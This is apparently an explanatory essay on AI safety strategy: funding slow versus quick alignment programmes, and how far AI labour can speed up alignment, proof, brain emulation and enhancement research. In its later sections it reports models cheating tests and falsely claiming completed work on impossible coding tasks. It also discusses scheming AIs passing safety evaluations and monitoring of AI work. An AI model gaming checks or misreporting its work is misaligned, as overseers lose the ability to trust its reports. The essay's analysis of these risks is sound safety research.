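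One breakthrough on Alexander's list did come from alignment research. While leading alignment work at OpenAI, Christiano invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Companies adopted it because it also made chatbots more useful. But it only added a stage of training to the same kind of network, so they did not have to give anything up.

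Alexander thinks leading companies will not risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion in which they would try proposals that they "already have lying around". A safer design would then have its best chance of replacing the present one, but only if its inventors had already made it work on a small scale.

### The value of a slow programme

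A funder choosing between a quick programme and a slow one has to consider how likely each is to finish in time. For a programme that needs L years, a rough estimate is

value ≈ chance that L years are available × chance of success in L years × benefit of success

Suppose one programme needs 3 years and has a 10% chance of success, and another needs 30 years and has a 50% chance. They cost the same and would bring the same benefit, B, if they succeeded. The funder thinks there is a 50% chance of having 3 years and a 5% chance of having 30.

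Neither figure is extreme. If Christiano's one in three chance of superintelligence applied to each year in turn, the chance of three years without it would be (2/3)³, or 30%. Under Lindy's Law, an advance as important as the transformer has a 23% chance of taking more than 30 years. Someone who sees a one in five chance that AI needs such an advance would therefore put the chance of having 30 years at about 5%.

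Suppose there is also a 20% chance that governments agree to halt the development of advanced AI and keep the halt in force for 30 years. The chance of having 3 years rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, and the chance of having 30 years rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24%.

| | 3-year programme | 30-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of a halt | 0.50 × 0.10 × B = 0.05B | 0.05 × 0.50 × B = 0.025B |
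| 20% chance of a 30-year halt | 0.60 × 0.10 × B = 0.06B | 0.24 × 0.50 × B = 0.12B |

If there is no chance of a halt, the quick programme is worth twice as much as the slow one. The two are worth the same when the chance of a halt is about 6%, and at 20% the slow programme is worth twice as much as the quick one. Even a funder who considers a halt very unlikely might therefore support the slow programme.

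However, the halt has to be long. After a ten-year halt, the slow programme would still need another twenty years, and its value would hardly rise above 0.025B. A pause of a few years could be enough for a team proving software correct, but not for an enhancement programme that depends on children who are not yet born.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that agreement among fewer than ten people could probably slow AI development. That may be true for the next year or two, but a 30-year halt would have to last through many changes of government and company leadership, while computers became cheaper and the ideas needed to build dangerous AI spread. A funder should therefore estimate the chance of a lasting halt separately from the chance of a brief slowdown.

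The calculation also ignores that ten quick programmes could run one after another in 30 years. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, there would be a 65% chance that at least one succeeded, compared with 50% for the slow programme. However, ten programmes would cost ten times as much and might all fail for the same reason. The calculation also leaves out the chance that somebody else solves the problem during those 30 years, which would make the slow programme less valuable.

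A slow programme can still produce useful results before it ends, such as the map of innate human drives that interests Byrnes. A funder could also pay for just the first experiments now, rather than all 30 years, and expand the programme if a halt became more likely.

### Three positions on what to fund

Google DeepMind explained in a 2025 paper why it plans its safety work around the present paradigm. It saw room for further progress from more computing power, more data and better algorithms, and thought powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. It therefore wanted safety measures it could put in place quickly with current methods. In terms of the formula, work on today's networks has a high chance of being ready in time, but it would lose much of its value if the leading AI of 2030 used a very different design.

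Carlsmith warns that pursuing provable safety can leave duller measures short of money. If the same budget could raise the chance that ordinary monitoring prevents a disaster by five percentage points, or the chance that a provably safe controller does so by one point, monitoring would be the better investment, even though the controller might offer a much stronger guarantee. This objection applies less to proofs that are already cheap, such as those used to make the computers running AI harder to break into.

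Benson-Tilsen wants some people to prepare for the possibility that AI takes decades, in which case human enhancement could still matter. Someone who gives that possibility only a 5% chance can agree with him, because another million dollars may achieve more in a neglected field than in a well-funded one. The argument is stronger for anyone who doubts that alignment can succeed in a few years, since a quick programme with almost no chance of success is worth little even if it is likely to finish.

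Mowshowitz's advice is compatible with parts of all three positions. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that AI will not transform the world in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case the transformation takes longer. A funder who followed this advice would pay mostly for work that could be useful within a year or two, and set aside some money for slower work.

### Where the money goes

Most large published commitments are for research that still uses neural networks. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes one of the largest, a grant to Resolution from an American philanthropic funder. $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to automate much of its alignment research. Its founders include members of the UK AI Security Institute's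 alignment team, which previously ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million research fund.

| Route | Programme | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning today's kind of AI | Resolution | $108 million, plus up to $52 million |
| Aligning today's kind of AI | UK Alignment Project | £30 million |
| Neural networks trained to predict without goals | LawZero's commitment from Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million |
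| Proof-based safety | Britain's Safeguarded AI programme | £59 million |
| Genetic enhancement | Primate tests for turning stem cells into embryos | $4 million needed, with no funder in early 2025 |
| Brain emulation | Prize for reading a memory from a preserved brain | $100,000 |

The table lists individual programmes, so it does not show each field's total spending. AI companies also fund their own alignment research. The last two rows are particularly incomplete, because medical research on stem cells, fertility treatment and neuroscience, including brain mapping, could help enhancement or emulation even if its funders have no interest in AI.

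The differences are still large. Resolution's full grant would pay for the missing primate tests 40 times over, or for the fruit fly emulation, which Schons thinks would cost about $100 million. Funders who expect superintelligence in two or three years and no long halt have good reason to spend this way. Funders campaigning for a halt of several decades have less reason to, because it would give the slower routes time to finish.

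## Whether AI labour could shorten the schedules

The schedules for enhanced adults and brain emulations mostly assume that people do the research. If AI did it ten times faster, a forty-year programme might seem to need only four years. But part of the forty years is waiting that no researcher can hurry, and AI labour shortens only the rest:

total time = time that nobody can hurry + remaining work / speed-up

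Suppose a team needs 20 years to develop embryo selection and editing, which is within Millidge's range, and the first children then take 20 years to grow up. If AI makes the development ten times as fast, the total falls from 40 years to 20 + 20/10 = 22 years. A hundredfold speed-up brings it to 20.2 years. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program will run on more processors.

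At the other extreme, a proof checker quickly accepts or rejects each proof an agent writes, so the agent can try again at once if it fails.

Writing specifications and world models also involves little waiting, at least for something like a supply chain. But AI speeds this work up less, because someone has to judge whether a formal statement captures what people meant. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, the alignment researcher David Africa guessed in March 2026 that AI would make this step about twice as fast in his field, and that it wouldn't bring a bigger speedup within 18 months.

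Brain emulation requires slow laboratory work as well as computing. Software can trace neurons faster, but machines still have to slice and photograph the tissue, and scientists can't speed up observations of how a synapse changes over several days. More microscopes would shorten the imaging, but manufacturers would first have to build thousands of them. Editing adult brains avoids the wait for children to grow up, but doctors would have to follow the first patients for years because harms such as cancer can appear late.

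| Work | Total without AI | Part that nobody can hurry | Speed-up of the rest | Total with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs for a program with an agreed specification | 3 years | 1 month | 40 | 2 months |
| Specification and world model for a supply chain | 3 years | 6 months | 2 | 1 year 9 months |
| Human brain emulation | 22 years | 8 years | 10 | 9 years 5 months |
| Editing adult brains | 25 years | 10 years | 10 | 11 years 6 months |
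| Enhanced children | 40 years | 20 years | 10 | 22 years |

The 40-fold speed-up comes from secunet's encryption module and the twofold speed-up from Africa. The 22 years for emulation is based on Schons's estimate of the late 2040s. The other figures are illustrative. The order of emulation and adult editing could easily be reversed, but both would take far longer than the one to three years in which several forecasters expect AI to replace the best human researchers.

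When a project combines several kinds of work, the kind that AI speeds up least soon takes up most of the time. For example, a project might need a year of proof writing and a year of specification writing, done one after the other. At the speeds in the table, the proofs would take nine days and the specification six months. Even if AI could write the proofs instantly, that would save only another nine days.

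### What AI has done for AI research

AI companies have used more of this labour than anyone else, and they disagree about how much it has helped. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

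The estimate relies partly on a general index of capability, which was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the index gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from other companies gave 1.4. METR was nevertheless confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but it acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

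Anthropic had given a lower figure in August, when it said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and described that estimate as more likely too high than too low. The two versions therefore differ mainly in wording.

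In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tries to measure how much of the company's research and development AI does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it AI did. By August, AI led 26% of the work, with people only supervising, and it did none of the work entirely on its own. Because Claude was rating its own contribution, the rise from under 1% in February is better evidence than the 26% figure.

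Google's account was very different. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and said that AI was automating some components while people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet on 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

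Both of Google's statements could be true, since AI can help greatly with parts of a project while a shortage of people or chips still limits the pace of the whole. The company also had reasons to describe the effect as small in a report on safety and large in an interview about its success. The evidence suggests that AI has modestly accelerated AI research overall, probably by no more than threefold at the company where the effect is best documented.

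### Much faster researchers, somewhat faster research

Doubling the speed of AI progress probably requires making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the required speedup in three steps.

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
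2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments on computers. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model makes the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of the labour. Doubling it then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour has to keep growing just to maintain the pace. Cotra therefore arrives at about ten times the labour, though she considers much higher and lower figures plausible.

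Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, close to her result. Neither figure was measured, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

The square root is still useful for thinking about other sciences. If laboratory experiments matter as much in neuroscience as computer experiments do in AI, ten times the labour would make neuroscience about 3.2 times as fast. Scientists could make up for scarce experiments by choosing better ones, so this model predicts a larger speedup than Amdahl's law does for very large amounts of labour. But it doesn't apply to the growth of a child, which no choice of experiment will speed up.

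Companies have also found that when AI speeds up one task, work can pile up at the next. At Anthropic, human code review has become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. If an engineer split the day evenly between writing and reviewing code, making the writing instant could at most double the engineer's output, unless AI took over the reviewing too.

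It is less clear how well AI can choose what to try. Anthropic had Claude propose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice was better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Complete projects are harder. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as a recently published one that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement that the published technique gave, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test used only one invention, so it is weak evidence about the average one, but research on a safer kind of AI would depend heavily on such inventions.

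### Analysis and experiments in biology

In biology and neuroscience, the largest measured gains are in analysing existing data. An 80-fold gain like that of Google's PATHFINDER software would have cut the checking of the male fly's neurons from 44 person-years to about seven person-months, but the team would still have had to prepare, slice and photograph the fly.

AI has also become good at repeating other people's analyses. The CORE-Bench test asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But because the test uses data that has already been collected, a model that passes it can check a biologist's calculations without being able to tell whether the cells would behave the same way again.

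Clinical trials are slower still. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, so an AI that designed it in minutes would have saved only about two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Manufacturing, testing and review took up almost all of the eleven months, even though governments paid to run many of the steps at once because of the emergency.

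Regulators could shorten some trials by accepting earlier signs of success, and AI might help find reliable ones. This works best when the benefit appears quickly. A memory drug could show an effect within weeks, but it would take many years to confirm that a treatment had made a scientist more creative without gradually damaging their judgement.

### Whether useful AI would come too late

Some critics of guaranteed safe AI accept that AI will help with proofs, but think it will help with world models only when it is too late. They argue that experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping without producing models good enough for proofs about the most serious threats. Human-level AI would, by definition, only match those experts, so the critics doubt that even thousands of times as many workers at that level would produce such models soon. They think a superintelligence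 might, but that the danger would already have arrived by then.

AI's abilities have advanced unevenly since 2024, but the argument assumes that AI has a single level of ability. General-purpose models went from struggling with short proofs to verifying an operating system without becoming superintelligent. Owen and Bye's test came later than many of those proofs, and the agents in it were still far worse than people at inventing a training technique. AI could similarly become excellent at building scientific models while remaining too weak at other things to escape human control. The abilities are not guaranteed to arrive in that order, but the critics are wrong to rule it out.

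The critics' doubts about world models have held up better. AI helped to improve the computer model behind the xv6 proof, where researchers could run tests on a real circuit board and get immediate results. Modelling of human bodies and societies has not advanced comparably, mainly because measurements are lacking, and more expert labour doesn't solve that. Even a superintelligence would need data from patients, or from something very like them, to learn how a new virus affects patients. The critics are therefore probably right about threats that involve bodies and societies, and too pessimistic about machines that people have designed.

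The same AI labour also brings the deadline closer. Suppose dangerous AI is four years away and AI labour then doubles the pace of AI progress, cutting that to two years. The supply-chain project in the table shrinks from three years to one year and nine months, but its margin falls from one year to three months because its overall speed-up of 1.7 is smaller than that doubling. Emulation gains more but still misses the deadline by more than seven years.

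METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, and Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that a trend with about a year of data will continue, so it is a weak basis for predicting a date, though a better reason not to plan on several years in which AI is very useful but not yet dangerous.

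### Automated alignment research and AI-assisted emulation

Carlsmith compares two ways of using AI labour before superintelligence arrives. One is to build what he calls an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. The other is to have AI develop brain emulation as fast as possible, so that emulated people can do the research.

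His case for the first option starts from the idea that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build an MVP and then get its help with the rest. Even if they could never do that, they might still manage an MVP. Its labour would be fast and plentiful, which matters if AI is also speeding up the development of more powerful AI.

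Emulation becomes attractive if people can't build a trustworthy MVP. To build one, they would need to give an AI at least some human-like values, which an emulated or enhanced person might have from the start. Carlsmith supports ethical and cautious work on enhancement, including using AI to speed it up.

He still wouldn't rely on emulation. Even with AI doing the research, he expects most versions of the plan to require developers to hold back more powerful AI for a significant time. Slower forms of enhancement would need a longer pause, and he worries that a worldwide pause would be hard to sustain. For the same reason, he wouldn't rely on a pause to let ordinary researchers solve alignment. The illustrative figures for emulation support his caution, since eight years of laboratory work is too long even if AI does everything else instantly.

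Emulation does have one advantage in his framework, which is that people are better at judging the research. He divides research into three kinds. In the first, success means raising a number, such as a benchmark score. The second is normal science, including biology and neuroscience, where experiments and mathematics expose mistakes. The third is conceptual research, such as philosophy, where people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. Alignment research includes a good deal of conceptual research, and humanity has a poor record of reaching agreement in it.

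So the faster option produces work that is harder to check. Carlsmith proposes starting with alignment research that people can test by experiment or formal proof, doing a great deal of it, and using the results to find better ways of judging the conceptual research. He lists several reasons this might fail, including too little time and too few good examples for the AI to learn from.

### Work that people can check

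People can accept a proof from an AI they don't trust if they chose the theorem. ARIA points out that a proof checker is harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, because the code must be correct in every case, not just the ones tested. It hopes AI companies will use its verification tasks to train their next models.

Carlsmith thinks developers could get useful work even from an AI that was secretly working against them if they had strong enough methods for checking it, though he considers this a frightening last resort. He is more hopeful about this with experiments and proofs than with conceptual arguments.

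In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a series of AI systems, each of which helps people assess whether the next one is safe. They argue that these assessments could be persuasive and disastrously wrong even if the AIs doing the research are not plotting anything, so the problem is wider than deliberate sabotage.

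Their reason is that the work includes "fuzzy" tasks, which, unlike proving a theorem, have no clear standard of success. One such task is deciding what an honesty test in a laboratory implies about a far more capable AI. Human judgement of such questions is often wrong in systematic ways. Physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, until experiments and relativity led them to abandon it. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a similar error, because they might discover it only by releasing a dangerous AI.

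Training makes this worse. Developers reward an AI for research that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some mistakes will also be unlike any that a person would make. For instance, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. Models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time.

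Studies that are each carried out correctly can still lead to a wrong conclusion if they share a false assumption. Suppose a new AI has a 50% chance of being a schemer. An honest AI passes every test, and a schemer passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance that the AI is scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same false theory and that a schemer would pass every one. After ten passes, the chance that the AI is scheming is then about 9%.

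The volume of work also makes it harder to check. According to IT之家, Anthropic's automatic monitoring of completed work flags about 100,000 records of AI conversations each week, and a person reviews only the 50 or so with the highest priority. That may be enough to catch agents that misuse their access, but it isn't enough to establish whether the research is right.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train AI on checkable tasks and learn to predict when the skill will carry over to fuzzy ones, or they could break a fuzzy judgement into parts that people can assess. Neither method is ready, because the first requires a theory of how training generalises and the second has no good way of recombining the parts when they depend on one another. Irving, who co-wrote the paper, has since joined Resolution, which plans to automate much of its own alignment research,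 so he evidently thinks the problem is worth working on and doesn't see it as a reason to give up on automation.

The alternative routes contain fuzzy tasks too:

| Task for an AI | What would reveal a mistake | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that code meets a specification | A proof checker | Minutes or hours |
| Trace a neuron through a stack of images | An expert, or a second program that works differently | Hours or days |
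| Predict what a genetic change does to a cell | A laboratory experiment | Weeks or months |
| Predict that an edited embryo will become a brilliant and kind adult | The person's life | Twenty years or more |
| Decide whether an emulation is a faithful copy of someone | Nobody has agreed on a test | Unknown |
| Decide whether a specification covers every serious harm | A harm that it left out | Possibly too late |

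The last three are the decisions that each route's safety depends on. AI labour could therefore make a route ready to use much sooner without making people any more certain that it was safe.

### Where the labour would do most good

One way to get AI's help without the danger is to train it only on biology. In September 2026 Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome Atlas, which it describes as a predictive map of every possible DNA letter change in the human genome. The genome has about 3 billion letters and each could change to any of three others, so there are about 9 billion possible changes, far more than laboratories could test. The atlas might help geneticists identify which of several neighbouring variants affects a trait. The difficulty of doing this is one of the main obstacles to editing embryos.

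A tool like this does not need to plan or pursue goals, so it could remain in use during a halt in the development of general AI. But the biological knowledge it provides could also help someone design a pathogen. It would speed up less of the work than a general AI scientist could, since people would still have to plan the experiments, run them and interpret surprising results. Predicting how a cell behaves would also fall far short of predicting intelligence, which depends on billions of cells developing together over many years.

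Extra AI labour shortens a schedule by the smallest proportion when most of the schedule is unavoidable waiting. If AI made the development of enhanced embryos twenty times as fast instead of ten, the total would fall from 22 years to 21. The same extra labour would cut emulation from about nine years and five months to eight years and eight months. In alignment research, which has few unavoidable waits, it could cut the time nearly in half, provided that people could tell good results from bad ones. Someone with a fixed amount of AI labour and only a few years to use it should therefore spend most of it on ordinary alignment and on formal proofs, where good results are easiest to tell from bad ones. If there were a halt of several decades, the case for spending it on biology would be much stronger.

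If the market decides, much of the AI labour will probably go to making AI more capable. Capability improvements are easy to measure, so developers can train AI to find them and see at once whether it has. Africa thinks alignment research depends more on turning vague worries into precise questions, and he expects AI to only double the speed of that step. Carlsmith takes some comfort that capabilities research also involves judgements that are hard to check, which should slow its automation and give companies a reason to solve that problem. Owen and Bye's result is consistent with this. But companies could automate enough of the measurable part of this research to reach dangerous AI while people were still needed for the rest.

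Safety researchers who speed up AI-assisted science may also speed up AI development, since a better automated scientist can also do AI research. Carlsmith thinks this shouldn't stop them, because companies already spend so much on capabilities that the researchers would add little. He also argues that they can concentrate on using existing AI labour, without trying to make more powerful AI arrive sooner.

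The companies that own the leading models decide how to divide the models' labour. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down improving AI's capabilities so that safety could catch up. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR was studying the company at the time and found that it was speeding up. Carlsmith thinks a slowdown would remain extremely valuable even if automated alignment research succeeded, because rushing that research while AI was rapidly improving itself would be very dangerous.
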